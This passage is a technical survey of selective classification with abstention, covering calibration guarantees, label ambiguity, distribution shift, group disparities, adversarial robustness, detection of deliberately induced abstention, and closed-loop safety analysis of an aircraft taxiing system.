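*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests, for each threshold, the hypothesis that its risk exceeds the cap. For selective classification, this is the binomial test. The paper's most useful idea for choosing a single threshold is to fix an order in advance, usually from strict to loose, and test each threshold in turn at the full $\delta$ until one fails. Dividing $\delta$ among the thresholds is unnecessary because the procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

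The order in which thresholds are tested matters. At a 1% cap and 95% confidence, a threshold that accepts fewer than 299 calibration images fails even with no errors, so a sequence that starts there stops immediately and certifies nothing. An engineer has to use other data to choose a starting threshold that accepts enough images. This was less of a problem in the ImageNet test in *Learn then Test*, where the cap was 15% and 25 accepted images without an error would have been enough.

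Another family of methods bounds the average loss instead of giving a bound that holds with a stated confidence. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that keeps the expected loss on the next input at or below $\alpha$, where the expectation is also taken over possible calibration sets. Its only assumption about the data is exchangeability, meaning that the calibration inputs and the next input could swap places without changing any probabilities. The loss must also never rise as the threshold becomes stricter. Selective risk violates this condition, because a stricter threshold can discard right answers and keep wrong ones. For some losses that violate it, the true risk can exceed $\alpha$ by almost any amount.

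The share of all inputs that the program accepts and gets wrong does satisfy the condition, because abstaining more never increases it. With 1,000 calibration images and a cap of 0.8% on this share, conformal risk control picks the loosest threshold that leaves at most seven such errors. At 80% coverage, the 0.8% cap corresponds to a selective risk of 1%.

The binomial test at 95% confidence would allow three errors instead of seven because it gives a stronger guarantee. One experiment on finding tumours in images set a 10% cap on the share of tumour pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded the cap. A manufacturer who calibrates once gets only one such split, which may be above the cap.

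Later work tries to extend such averages to accepted inputs. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition on the loss with a stability condition, which limits how much the chosen threshold may depend on any one data point. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) includes the new image's confidence score, which requires no label, when computing the threshold. If the threshold came from the calibration images alone, the accepted images would no longer be exchangeable with the new one. This method gives an exact guarantee on both coverage and selective risk, but it requires repeating the calculation for every image. A faster variant reuses the thresholds and offers a high-probability guarantee instead.

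However, Xu and colleagues let the program return a set of classes for an accepted input, and it can always reduce its loss by making the set larger. This works well with 1,000 classes, but the crossing program has only two. If it returns both, it is abstaining, yet the input still counts as accepted.

In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) distinguish two quantities. The first is the expected loss from accepted inputs, averaged over all inputs, so a program that accepts 10% of images and gets 10% of those wrong scores 1%. The second is the expected value, over batches, of the average loss on a batch's accepted inputs, which counts as zero if none are accepted. For large batches the second quantity approaches selective risk, but for a batch of one it equals the first. Large batches suit a laboratory that screens thousands of compounds at once, which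 is one of Bai and Jin's applications. A car has to deal with each image as it arrives, so the guarantee only weakly limits the error rate among accepted images.

*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) presents the method that comes closest to meeting the full requirement. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the threshold it returns meets both the cap on selective risk and the floor on coverage, even though the method uses the same data to choose the threshold from a list and to certify it. The method also gives a lower bound on the system's usefulness, which assigns a value to accepted inputs and a penalty to abstentions. When no threshold qualifies, it returns "infeasible". In a simulation with 16 settings, eight never produced a certificate, and none of the 150 certificates from the other eight was wrong.

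Yu and Liu's theorem requires a large calibration set. For 35 thresholds, a coverage floor of 1% and 95% confidence, it needs about 32,000 images. Raising the floor to 80% reduces that requirement to about 400, but the risk test then needs more. A program with 80% coverage and no errors would need about 2,600 accepted images to pass a 1% cap. Dividing $\delta$ by 35 and using the binomial equation would reduce this to about 650. Yu and Liu's formula is designed for losses that can take any value in a range, such as the share of mislabelled pixels, and for systems that accept very few inputs. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the older binomial calculation needs fewer images.

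All these guarantees hold only for data like the calibration set. Yu and Liu, for example, present their results on a newer version of ImageNet as descriptive and claim no guarantee for them.

### Who decides what counts as an error?

The check needs labels only for accepted images, but the crossing program's 800 accepted images can still include cases like the man with one foot on the kerb.

*Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens in collections of street images. A person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, and a person riding one is a rider. A common rule counts someone sitting on a bicycle at a red light as a pedestrian if at least one foot is on the ground. This makes the distinction clear, but in many images the foot is hidden or too blurred to see. More rules would cover more cases, but eventually annotators couldn't remember them all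 and would make mistakes as a result.

The same paper measures ambiguity from the votes of several annotators who can answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell". If $n$ people vote and $n_?$ of them can't tell, the score is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{n_?}{n}\right) \cdot 2\left|\frac{n_{\text{yes}}}{n - n_?} - \frac{1}{2}\right|.$$

It is 0 when everyone votes yes and 1 when the votes split evenly or nobody can tell. Five yes votes, four no votes and one "can't tell" give 0.9.

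Schwirten and colleagues removed test images whose ambiguity score was above a cut-off, which improved every measure for both detectors they compared. They estimated the votes with a model instead of collecting new ones. They also found that ambiguity goes along with occlusion, so dropping ambiguous images drops a disproportionate number of half-hidden pedestrians, who are really there and whom a car must not hit. The choice of cut-off also affects which images are removed. The paper uses both 0.5 and 0.65, and an image with seven votes to three, which scores 0.6, is ambiguous only under the first.

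Another approach leaves the disputed cases in the data and does not score them. In *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking people in video, detecting people in certain ambiguous classes, such as those sitting or lying down, does not change a program's score.

The scoring rule can decide whether a program passes. Suppose the crossing program accepted 800 images, 20 of them borderline. Suppose it made three errors on the other 780 and disagreed with the majority of annotators on five of the borderline images. Suppose also that annotators split evenly on each borderline image except for one deciding vote, and that the program output "clear" for 12 of the 20.

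| How to score the 20 borderline images | Errors | 95% upper limit | Passes a 1% cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority vote is right | 8 of 800 | 1.8% | No |
| Leave them out | 3 of 780 | 0.99% | Yes |
| Either answer is right | 3 of 800 | 0.97% | Yes |
| One annotator, picked at random, is right | About 13 of 800 | 2.6% | No |
| "Pedestrian" is right | 15 of 800 | 2.9% | No |
| Only abstaining is right | 23 of 800 | 4.0% | No |

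Accepting either answer is the most convenient rule, but it hides errors. Li shows that a classifier's original errors always fall into three groups: those that still count as errors, those avoided by abstaining, and those that a looser definition of "correct" has turned into successes. Abstaining avoided 52 of the crossing program's 60 original errors, leaving 8. Under the lenient rule, 5 of those 8 count as successes and only 3 as errors, although the program's outputs are the same. Li recommends reporting the errors reclassified as successes alongside any reduction in risk.

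Picking one annotator at random fits the theory best, because the distribution $P$ already treats the label of a disputed image as random. But then even a program that has correctly learned that annotators are split can avoid errors on disputed images only by abstaining. Treating every borderline person as a pedestrian suits a car better, since a wrong "pedestrian" will probably cause only an unnecessary stop. But this sharpens the definition of the concept, so the specification writer has to decide the borderline cases, which abstention was supposed to make unnecessary.

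Whatever the rule, the annotators should mark the borderline images among all 800 before they see the program's answers. If they recheck only the eight apparent errors, they can reclassify a mistake as borderline, but they will miss equally doubtful images among the answers counted as correct. That biases the error count in the program's favour.

In the table, only the rule that counts abstaining as the sole right answer tests whether the program abstains when the concept itself is unsettled. Under this rule, the crossing program, with its three clear errors, could meet the 1% cap only by abstaining on all 20 borderline images. Neither its training nor its threshold has prepared it to do that.

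## What can go wrong when the requirement is met?

If the crossing program passes its test, with selective risk of at most 1% and coverage of at least 80%, those limits hold only for the distribution $P$ that supplied the test images. The program can still fail people in four ways. The car may encounter images that $P$ does not describe, the errors may fall mostly on a few people, someone may alter the images, or the company that runs the program may make it abstain without good reason.

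### When the inputs change

A program's confidence score often drops on unfamiliar images, which makes it abstain more, but the drop is too small to keep its accepted outputs reliable. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) set thresholds on clean ImageNet photographs and applied them to corrupted copies. Its system returns every class that passes the threshold and abstains when none does. The last column below is calculated from the published shares.

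| Corruption | Images with no answer | Answers that include the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, moderate | 6% | 90% |
| Blur, moderate | 27% | 68% |
| Blur, severe | 50% | 46% |
| Elastic distortion, severe | 16% | 32% |
| Contrast, severe | 76% | 22% |

Even the last column is generous, because an answer that lists several classes counts as correct if one of them is right. The abstention rate is also a poor indicator of errors. Severe elastic distortion, which bends the image locally, caused fewer abstentions than moderate blur, but the remaining answers were wrong about twice as often.

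Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, ran a similar test on networks that detect cars with LiDAR, a laser sensor. They chose a threshold in clear weather so that, averaged over frames, at most 10% of accepted detections would be wrong. On held-out data, the average error rate among accepted detections was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain.

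The confidence score separated right from wrong detections as well in rain as before. But the detector made more mistakes, with the wrong share of all its detections rising from 33% to 42%, and the mistakes were spread differently over the frames. Suppose a threshold lets through 95% of a program's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If 5% of all answers are wrong, the selective risk is about 1.1%. If rain raises that share to 20%, the same threshold gives a selective risk of 5%, even though a measure of ranking quality would show no change.

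These results assume that frames are independent, but consecutive frames are not. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of their 240 tests gave a definite result. Showing that a 10% limit holds takes at least 36 independent recordings with no wrong detections, so their 24 rain recordings, each about 20 seconds long, were too few to show that it holds in rain. Fewer recordings can show that a limit is broken if many of their detections are wrong, but none of the tests on whole recordings found a broken limit.

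If the engineer knows how the mix of images has changed, reweighting the calibration images can correct the check. If snow made up 1% of the calibration set and makes up 30% of the images on the road, each snowy calibration image gets a weight of 30. Reweighting assumes that a given image would still get the same label, and it makes the result depend heavily on a few snowy images.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) works out how much data such a check needs when it must certify both a cap on selective risk and a floor on coverage. Checking the cap takes labelled images from the old distribution, while checking the floor takes only unlabelled images from the new one. The closer the floor is to the highest coverage the program could achieve under the cap, the more labels the check needs, and halving the distance takes about four times as many. If the engineer knows only an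 upper limit on how much more common any kind of image has become, no procedure can match one that uses the exact ratios, however much data the engineer collects.

In 1,024 simulated settings, the check certified 583 when it used exact ratios and 8 when it used estimated ratios, with no false certificates in either case. When a question-answering system moved from one collection of texts to another, the check refused to certify it. The operator learns from a refusal that the old test no longer applies, but can't learn this from the abstention rate.

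### Learning to abstain on unfamiliar inputs

The methods so far take the classifier as given and adjust its threshold. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, instead build abstention on unfamiliar inputs into the learning itself. The learner gets labelled examples from a distribution $P$ and unlabelled examples from a second distribution $Q$, which may be completely different. It must keep two numbers small:

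$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[x \text{ accepted and misclassified}] \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_{x\sim P}[\text{abstain on } x].$$

The second number is measured on $P$ because a learner may have to abstain on all of $Q$ if $Q$ contains nothing familiar. If replacing 30% of a sample from $P$ could turn it into a sample from $Q$, the learner's abstention rate is at most 30 percentage points higher on $Q$ than on $P$.

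Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labelled examples.
2. Search the same family of classifiers for one that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the accepted new inputs.
3. If there is one, abstain from now on wherever the two disagree, and search again.
4. If there is none, stop.

The true labelling rule is assumed to be in the family, and it agrees with $h$ on every training example. If it disagreed with $h$ on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the accepted new inputs, the search would have found it or a similar rule. So when the search stops, $h$ errs on at most that share of the new inputs in hand. Each round removes more than a share $\epsilon$ of them, so there are at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds.

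El-Yaniv and Wiener's agreement strategy also compares classifiers that fit the training data, but it abstains wherever any two disagree. For some families of classifiers, it therefore abstains on every new input. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval on a line, and every training example is a "no". Any new point lies in some short interval that misses all the training examples, so two classifiers that fit the data disagree about it. Goldwasser and colleagues use the new unlabelled inputs to do better. Their method abstains only in gaps between training examples that hold more than $k$ new inputs, and answers "no" everywhere else. The true interval lies inside one gap, so the method makes at most $k$ errors.

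The guarantee is expensive in data. With $n$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled examples, it holds with probability $1-\delta$ for an abstention rate on $P$ of at most

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

and an error rate on $Q$ of at most $2\epsilon^*$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For the cut-offs at the kerb $d$ is 1, and reaching $\epsilon^* = 5\%$ with 95% confidence takes about 38,000 examples of each kind. For neural networks, $d$ is typically at least as large as the number of weights, so the formula gives no useful limit. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square root is unavoidable for some families.

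The labelling rule must also be the same for both distributions, so the method does not help if a new law changes what counts as being on the crossing. The error rate is a share of all inputs from $Q$, as in the security programs that Li studied, so the guarantee does not limit selective risk.

The search in step 2 is also hard to compute, because like Wiener and El-Yaniv's strategy it has to find the classifier with the fewest training errors. Later work made progress by restricting the problem:

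| Work | What it may decline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, 2024 | Single inputs, or the whole set | Efficient methods for flat boundaries and decision trees, if the training inputs follow a standard distribution such as a Gaussian |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025 | The whole set | First efficient methods for some neural networks that predict a number |
| Klivans and colleagues, 2026 | Both | The two tasks are equally hard if the training inputs may follow any distribution |

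*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gives an algorithm for flat boundaries that runs in about $s^{\log 1/\epsilon}$ time, where $s$ is the number of measurements per input. Earlier methods took time exponential in a power of $s$. But the new running time assumes perfect labels. With noisy labels the exponent is roughly $1/\epsilon^4$, which is 10,000 for $\epsilon = 0.1$.

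*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of smooth units that runs in time polynomial in all parameters, given suitable bounded training inputs. For even a single ReLU unit, the running time is exponential in $1/\epsilon$.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that declining a whole test set is no easier than picking out individual inputs to decline. An algorithm that declines a set must have detected some difference between the old inputs and the new ones. That difference yields a weak detector for single inputs, and the paper shows how to combine many weak detectors into a strong one.

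Even flat boundaries are therefore hard to learn in this way when the training inputs can follow any distribution. An efficient method would also learn DNF formulas (an "or" of several "and" conditions), a problem that has been open for decades. The difficulty disappears if the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses. For the crossing, that would mean sending an annotator made-up images, some of which may not show anything recognizable.

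### Groups inside the average

When the mix of inputs changes, the mix of groups often changes too. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested this on a program that decides whether an image is real or made by one of seven image generators. In each trial, they set a threshold to cap selective risk at 20% using images from four generators, then tested it on the other three. Selective risk never exceeded the cap when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators, but it did in 21% of trials with two of them and in every trial with all three.

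The error rate had been high on the hard generators all along. With a threshold calibrated on all the generators together, fakes passed as real made up at most 2% of accepted images for two of the generators and between 23% and 30% for two others, but the low rates offset the high ones in the overall rate.

The smaller a group is, the higher its selective risk can be while the overall average still meets the requirement. If a group makes up a share $s$ of the accepted images, a cap of $r$ on the overall selective risk limits the group's own selective risk only to $r/s$. With a 1% cap, the selective risk can reach 5% for a group that makes up 20% of accepted images, and 50% for one that makes up 2%, perhaps people in wheelchairs.

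Abstaining can raise average accuracy while widening the differences between groups, even though the worst-off group has the most errors to remove. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that this tended to happen on five collections of images and texts. For some groups, accuracy fell as the program abstained more.

Their explanation uses the margin $M$, which is the program's confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. With a threshold $\tau$, the program accepts an input when $|M| \ge \tau$, so its accuracy on accepted inputs is

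$$A(\tau) = \frac{\Pr(M \ge \tau)}{\Pr(M \ge \tau) + \Pr(M \le -\tau)}.$$

If a group's margins follow a bell curve, raising the threshold removes the middle and leaves the two tails. When the group's accuracy without abstention is above 50%, the right-hand tail is larger and accuracy rises with the threshold, but below 50% the left-hand tail is larger and accuracy falls. Jones and colleagues prove this for a wider class of symmetric curves.

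The next table applies the formula to three invented groups with bell-shaped margins of equal width, at a threshold of one standard deviation.

| Share of people | Accuracy without abstention | Coverage | Accuracy on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 74% | 99.5% |
| 8% | 75% | 42% | 88.8% |
| 2% | 40% | 33% | 31.6% |

Average accuracy rises from 92.3% to 98.3%, but the smallest group gets far fewer answers, and those it gets are less accurate. The effect on the middle group is less clear, because its accuracy gets closer to the largest group's while its error rate goes from 5 times the largest group's to about 20 times.

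Accuracy on a two-way question can fall below 50% when a program relies on a shortcut. One of the collections shows waterbirds and landbirds, with most waterbirds photographed in front of water. A network that has learned to rely on the background will confidently classify a waterbird on land as a landbird. Raising the confidence threshold then removes the network's less confident correct answers before it removes these errors.

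As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained networks to reduce the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss, which brought the groups to similar accuracy before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy in every group. Their method requires knowing each training example's group. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, prove that abstention improves performance on all groups if the features the network computes predict the label equally well whichever group a person belongs to. They add a penalty during training that pushes the network towards this condition.

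A designer who cannot retrain the model can calculate a threshold for each group and apply the strictest to everyone. In Zhou and Wang's simulation with a 10% cap, this reduced the share of trials that broke the cap from 27% to 1%. It also cut coverage from 62% to 2%, because the strictest threshold came from the hardest group and each group had only 200 calibration examples.

Separate thresholds would keep more coverage, but the program would then abstain more often on the groups it handles worst. If abstaining means waiting for a human decision, people in those groups would wait more often. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their own method where the training data leave some people out. They would prefer more diverse data, or no machine learning at all.

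### Altered inputs

Someone who knows a network's weights can compute a small change to an image, often invisible to people, that changes the network's output. The same method can push the confidence score of the wrong output above the threshold, so abstention alone does not protect against these attacks.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an output to the network that means "cannot certify". Let $j$ be the class with the largest raw number $z_j$. For every other class $i$, the designer needs a constant $K_{ij}$ that limits how much the difference $z_j - z_i$ can change when the image moves by one unit of distance. The extra output is

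$$z_\bot(x) = \max_{i \ne j}\left[z_i(x) + \varepsilon K_{ij}\right],$$

and the network returns $j$ only if $z_j(x) > z_\bot(x)$. In that case, no change of size $\varepsilon$ or less can close the gap between $j$ and any other class.

Suppose the crossing program computes 2.0 for "pedestrian" and 0.5 for "clear", and that the difference changes by at most 5 per unit of change in the image. For $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the extra output is $0.5 + 5 \times 0.2 = 1.5$, so the program returns "pedestrian". For $\varepsilon = 0.4$, it is 2.5, so the program abstains. Leino and colleagues compute constants such as this 5 by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a distance. This overestimates the true rate, so a network may abstain on images whose classification no small change could flip. They include the extra output in training, which trains the network to keep the constants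 low.

The certificate guarantees that the original network gives the same class to every image within distance $\varepsilon$ of this one, but not that the class is correct. A program that outputs "clear" for every image has constants of zero, so it receives a certificate on every image for any $\varepsilon$. A network that misclassifies a woman behind a pram by a wide margin also receives a certificate for that image.

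The distance is also small. On CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 36/255$, measured as straight-line distance between images with pixel values from 0 to 1. That allows a change of 36 brightness steps out of 255 in one colour of one pixel, or about two thirds of a step in every colour of every pixel. Rain, a sticker or a shadow changes an image far more. At this distance, the network classified about 77% of images correctly, and about 58% were both correctly classified and certified.

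An attacker can still make the system abstain. A change within $\varepsilon$ cannot turn a certified "pedestrian" into "clear", but it can remove the answer unless the original gap was large enough to certify a distance of $2\varepsilon$. If the car brakes whenever the system abstains, an attacker could stop it this way.

An attacker is also not limited to nearby inputs. Someone who finds a single image that the program accepts and gets wrong can send it a thousand times, and a fixed threshold will accept it every time. Rejectron can respond to this because it examines the new inputs together, and its guarantee also holds when an adversary who knows $h$ replaces any number of them. In one experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues took handwritten letters that had been misread and repeated them many times in the test set. A variant of the algorithm abstained on most of them.

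A car can't wait for a batch. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, study inputs that arrive one at a time, with an adversary's inputs mixed among the ordinary ones. Every mistake counts, but an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, it makes at most

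$$\frac{d \ln(1+T)}{\ln(4/3)}$$

mistakes in $T$ rounds and on average at most two needless abstentions. For the kerb cut-offs and a million images, this is 48 mistakes, however many images the adversary adds.

If the learner does not know the distribution, the guarantee is much weaker. When an adversary fixes all the inputs in advance, a learner can keep both mistakes and needless abstentions to the order of $\sqrt{dT}$, or about a thousand each in a million rounds. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor in general. The adversary chooses only the images, and the correct label always follows one fixed rule from a known family. The model therefore does not cover images of people with one foot on the kerb if annotators disagree about them.

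### Abstaining on purpose

The requirement does not limit which 20% of inputs the program may abstain on. A lender using a selective classifier could abstain on applicants from one neighbourhood, send them to a slow manual queue, and tell them the model was unsure. If these applicants are 3% of the total, coverage falls by at most three percentage points, and the selective risk may hardly change.

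*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a lender could train a model to abstain on a chosen group of applicants. The attack, Mirage, trains the network normally except in a targeted region of inputs, where it trains the network to give nearly equal scores to all classes, with a slight edge for the correct one. With two classes, the target might be 0.6 for the correct class and 0.4 for the other. The network still ranks the correct class first, so its accuracy looks normal, but a threshold of 0.9 makes it abstain on everyone in the region.

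This can be detected, because the answers in that region have a score of 0.6 but are right nearly every time. Trained networks usually err the other way, with scores that are too high. An auditor can therefore compare scores with accuracy on a reference set of labelled cases. But the lender may refuse to reveal its model, and a dishonest lender could report scores that the model never produced.

Rabanser and colleagues solve this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender first commits to its model, which fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then proves that the model's scores on the auditor's reference set match its accuracy within an agreed tolerance. For each applicant, it can also prove that the score came from the same model.

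The check can find a mismatch only if the reference set contains people from the targeted region. The comparison also has to be made separately for each range of scores. Suppose the region holds 300 of 10,000 reference cases, with scores of 0.6 and 98% accuracy. Averaged over all cases, the mismatch is only about 1.1 percentage points. Within the range around 0.6, it is 38 points if the range contains no other cases. If the range also contains 700 genuinely doubtful cases with 60% accuracy, accuracy across the range is 71% and the mismatch shrinks to 11 points.

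A lender can also send the neighbourhood's applicants to the slow queue without falsifying the model's confidence. If it collects little data there, the model will be uncertain about those applicants, but its scores will match its accuracy and the proof will still succeed. To detect this, an auditor would have to measure coverage in the neighbourhood itself, which takes no labels, and investigate why it is low.

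### On average, per group, per input

The statistical check guarantees only an average. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) states this explicitly for a certified CIFAR-10 classifier, whose guarantee covers the error rate over a population, not individual images, the particular test set or shifted data. Gogulapati also tested whether measuring how far an image lies from familiar ones would help. With the error rate capped at 5%, adding this distance to the confidence score lowered coverage from 84.8% to 80.6%. All the images were clean, so the result shows that the extra signal can reduce coverage on familiar inputs, but not whether it would help in snow.

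A promise for each group requires a separate check for each group. Checking a 1% cap takes 299 error-free images for one group and about 6,000 for 20 groups, or about 12,000 if the 5% chance of a false pass has to cover all the groups together. Somebody must also choose the groups in advance. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether a person is a child, uses a wheelchair or is out after dark, make 1,024 combinations and would need over 300,000 images. People in a group that nobody listed are covered only by the promise about the average.

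Counting errors on a test set cannot guarantee a correct answer on each input, however large the test set is. If a program that passes the test is changed to give a wrong answer on one particular image, it will pass just as often, because that image will almost certainly never be in a test set. A guarantee for a single input therefore has to rest on an assumption about the world or on a property of the program. El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy guarantees correct answers on every accepted input if the correct rule is among its hypotheses. Leino and colleagues' method needs no such assumption, but it guarantees only that a small change to an input will not alter the answer.

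## How does abstention change the safety of the whole system?

Even if the crossing program met its limits on selective risk and coverage in every kind of weather and for every group of people, we could not work out from those two figures how often the car would hit somebody. Selective risk is an average over separate images, but an accident usually takes a run of bad outputs, and each output changes the car's speed or position and therefore the next image. Missing a pedestrian 80 metres away does no harm if the program finds her in the next image, but at 10 metres the car may have no later chance to brake. Abstentions also matter more at some moments than at others.

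### Which mistakes an aircraft can survive

Boeing developed an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller then steers left, right or straight on, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. The system fails if the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the line or its heading is more than 35 degrees off.

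Corina Păsăreanu works out which wrong estimates this system can tolerate in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. The analysis divides positions into left, centre and right, and headings into left, straight and right, so TaxiNet can report nine combinations. The table counts how many of the nine would take the aircraft out of bounds.

| True position and heading | Estimates that lead out of bounds |
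|---|---|
| Centre, pointing straight | 0 of 9 |
| Centre, pointing left | 3 of 9 |
| Right, pointing straight | 3 of 9 |
| Right, pointing right | 6 of 9 |

No single estimate can immediately harm an aircraft that is on the line and pointing straight. But a wrong estimate can make the controller steer right, which leaves the aircraft on the right-hand side and pointing right. From there, only three estimates keep it in bounds. Two of them are wrong, but the controller steers left in response to all three, so the error doesn't change the steering.

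Suppose a network makes the controller steer the wrong way on 1% of images, wherever the aircraft is. Starting from the centre line, the chance of two such errors in a row is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the network is still wrong 1% of the time on the centre line, but wrong half the time once the first error has left the aircraft off to one side and pointing outwards. The chance of two errors in a row becomes 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200. If 1% of the test images show the aircraft in that position, the error rate on the whole test set rises only from 1% to about 1.5%.

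The example is invented, but the real network has a similar weakness. It performs best on the centre line, probably because most of its training images showed aircraft following the line.

The effect of an abstention also depends on the aircraft's position. If the controller responds by steering straight, the aircraft on the line is unaffected, but the aircraft to the right of the line and pointing right leaves the taxiway.

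### Reading the camera again

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway, with and without a form of abstention. Nobody can write down an exact model of a camera, the weather and a large neural network. They replaced all three with a table of error frequencies, which they counted on 11,108 labelled images. For the heading, the counts were:

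| True heading | Network's output: straight | Network's output: left | Network's output: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

The network gets the heading right in 4,748 of 7,035 images (67.5%) when the aircraft points straight, 95.7% of the time when it points left, and only 51.6% of the time when it points right.

At each step, the model draws an estimate at random, using the frequencies in the row for the aircraft's true state. The controller steers based on that estimate, and the aircraft moves to a new state. This is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. A program called PRISM can calculate the exact chance of a failure within a given number of steps, without simulating individual trips.

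The abstention comes from a guard, a set of rules about the values of individual neurons inside the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues derived the rules from images on which the network's estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If a new image matches one of the rules, the system discards it and reads the camera again. After discarding $M$ images in a row, it aborts and hands control to a fail-safe mechanism, such as the pilot.

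Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed the guard, a coverage of 82.1%. The network got the position right on 65.8% of those, compared with 62.4% of all images, and the heading right on 76.0%, compared with 70.0%. The guard is not very selective. By these figures, about 58% of the discarded images had a wrong heading, but more than 800 had a right one.

The published charts show the chance of leaving the taxiway without listing the values, but they can be calculated from the model:

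| | Leaves the taxiway within 4 steps | Leaves the taxiway within 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Without the guard | about 0.9% | about 21% |
| With the guard | about 0.4% | about 14% |

With the guard, the chance of aborting is of the order of one in a million.

The selective risk alone does not predict how often the aircraft leaves the taxiway. An accepted image has a 24% chance of a wrong heading and a 34% chance of a wrong position, yet the aircraft has only a 0.4% chance of leaving the taxiway within four steps. Over 30 steps the chance is 35 times as high, although the selective risk is the same. The guard also has a larger effect on the system than on the network. An aircraft that starts on the line leaves the taxiway only after several wrong outputs, so the effect of a modest cut in the error rate compounds, and the guard more than halves the risk over four steps. The four-step risk is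 the relevant one for this system, which steers the aircraft only from one waypoint to the next.

### When failures come in runs

The one-in-a-million chance of aborting depends on two assumptions. The first is that reading the camera again takes no time, so the aircraft in the model stays where it is until an image passes the guard. A real aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second and pointing 30 degrees to the right would move 2.5 metres sideways during a second of failed readings, nearly a third of the way from the line to the limit.

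The second assumption is that failures are independent. Each reading fails with probability 0.179 whatever happened to the one before, so ten failures in a row have a probability of $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. But images fail for reasons such as glare, and the sun will still be there a tenth of a second later. Suppose that the first reading fails with probability 0.179 and that, after a failure, the next reading fails with probability $r$. The chance of $M$ failures in a row is then

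$$0.179 \times r^{M-1}.$$

| Chance $r$ that a failure follows a failure | 3 failures in a row | 10 failures in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.179 (independent) | 0.6% | 0.000003% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.03% |
| 0.9 | 14.5% | 6.9% |
| 0.99 | 17.5% | 16.4% |
| 1 | 17.9% | 17.9% |

If glare persists through every attempt, the chance of aborting approaches 18%, about five million times the figure for independent failures. The share of images that pass the guard is 82.1% in every row, so you can't tell from coverage which row applies. Going from three attempts to ten cuts the chance of aborting by a factor of more than 100,000 when failures are independent, but only by half when $r$ is 0.9.

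The model also uses the same pass rate for every position and heading, though Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that a separate rate for each state would be more precise. This could matter a great deal, because a guard that detects likely errors should reject inputs most often where the network is weakest, away from the centre line. The aircraft would then lose its estimates in the positions where it most needs to steer.

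A smaller problem is the zero in the heading table. None of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left produced the output "right", so the model gives this error a probability of zero, although the error would turn the aircraft further left. By the binomial calculation for error-free tests, its true rate could be as high as 0.14%. This probably matters little here, because the opposite error, "left" for an aircraft pointing right, has a rate of 10.7%. In a network that made few errors of any kind, a wrongly assumed zero could leave out most of the remaining risk.

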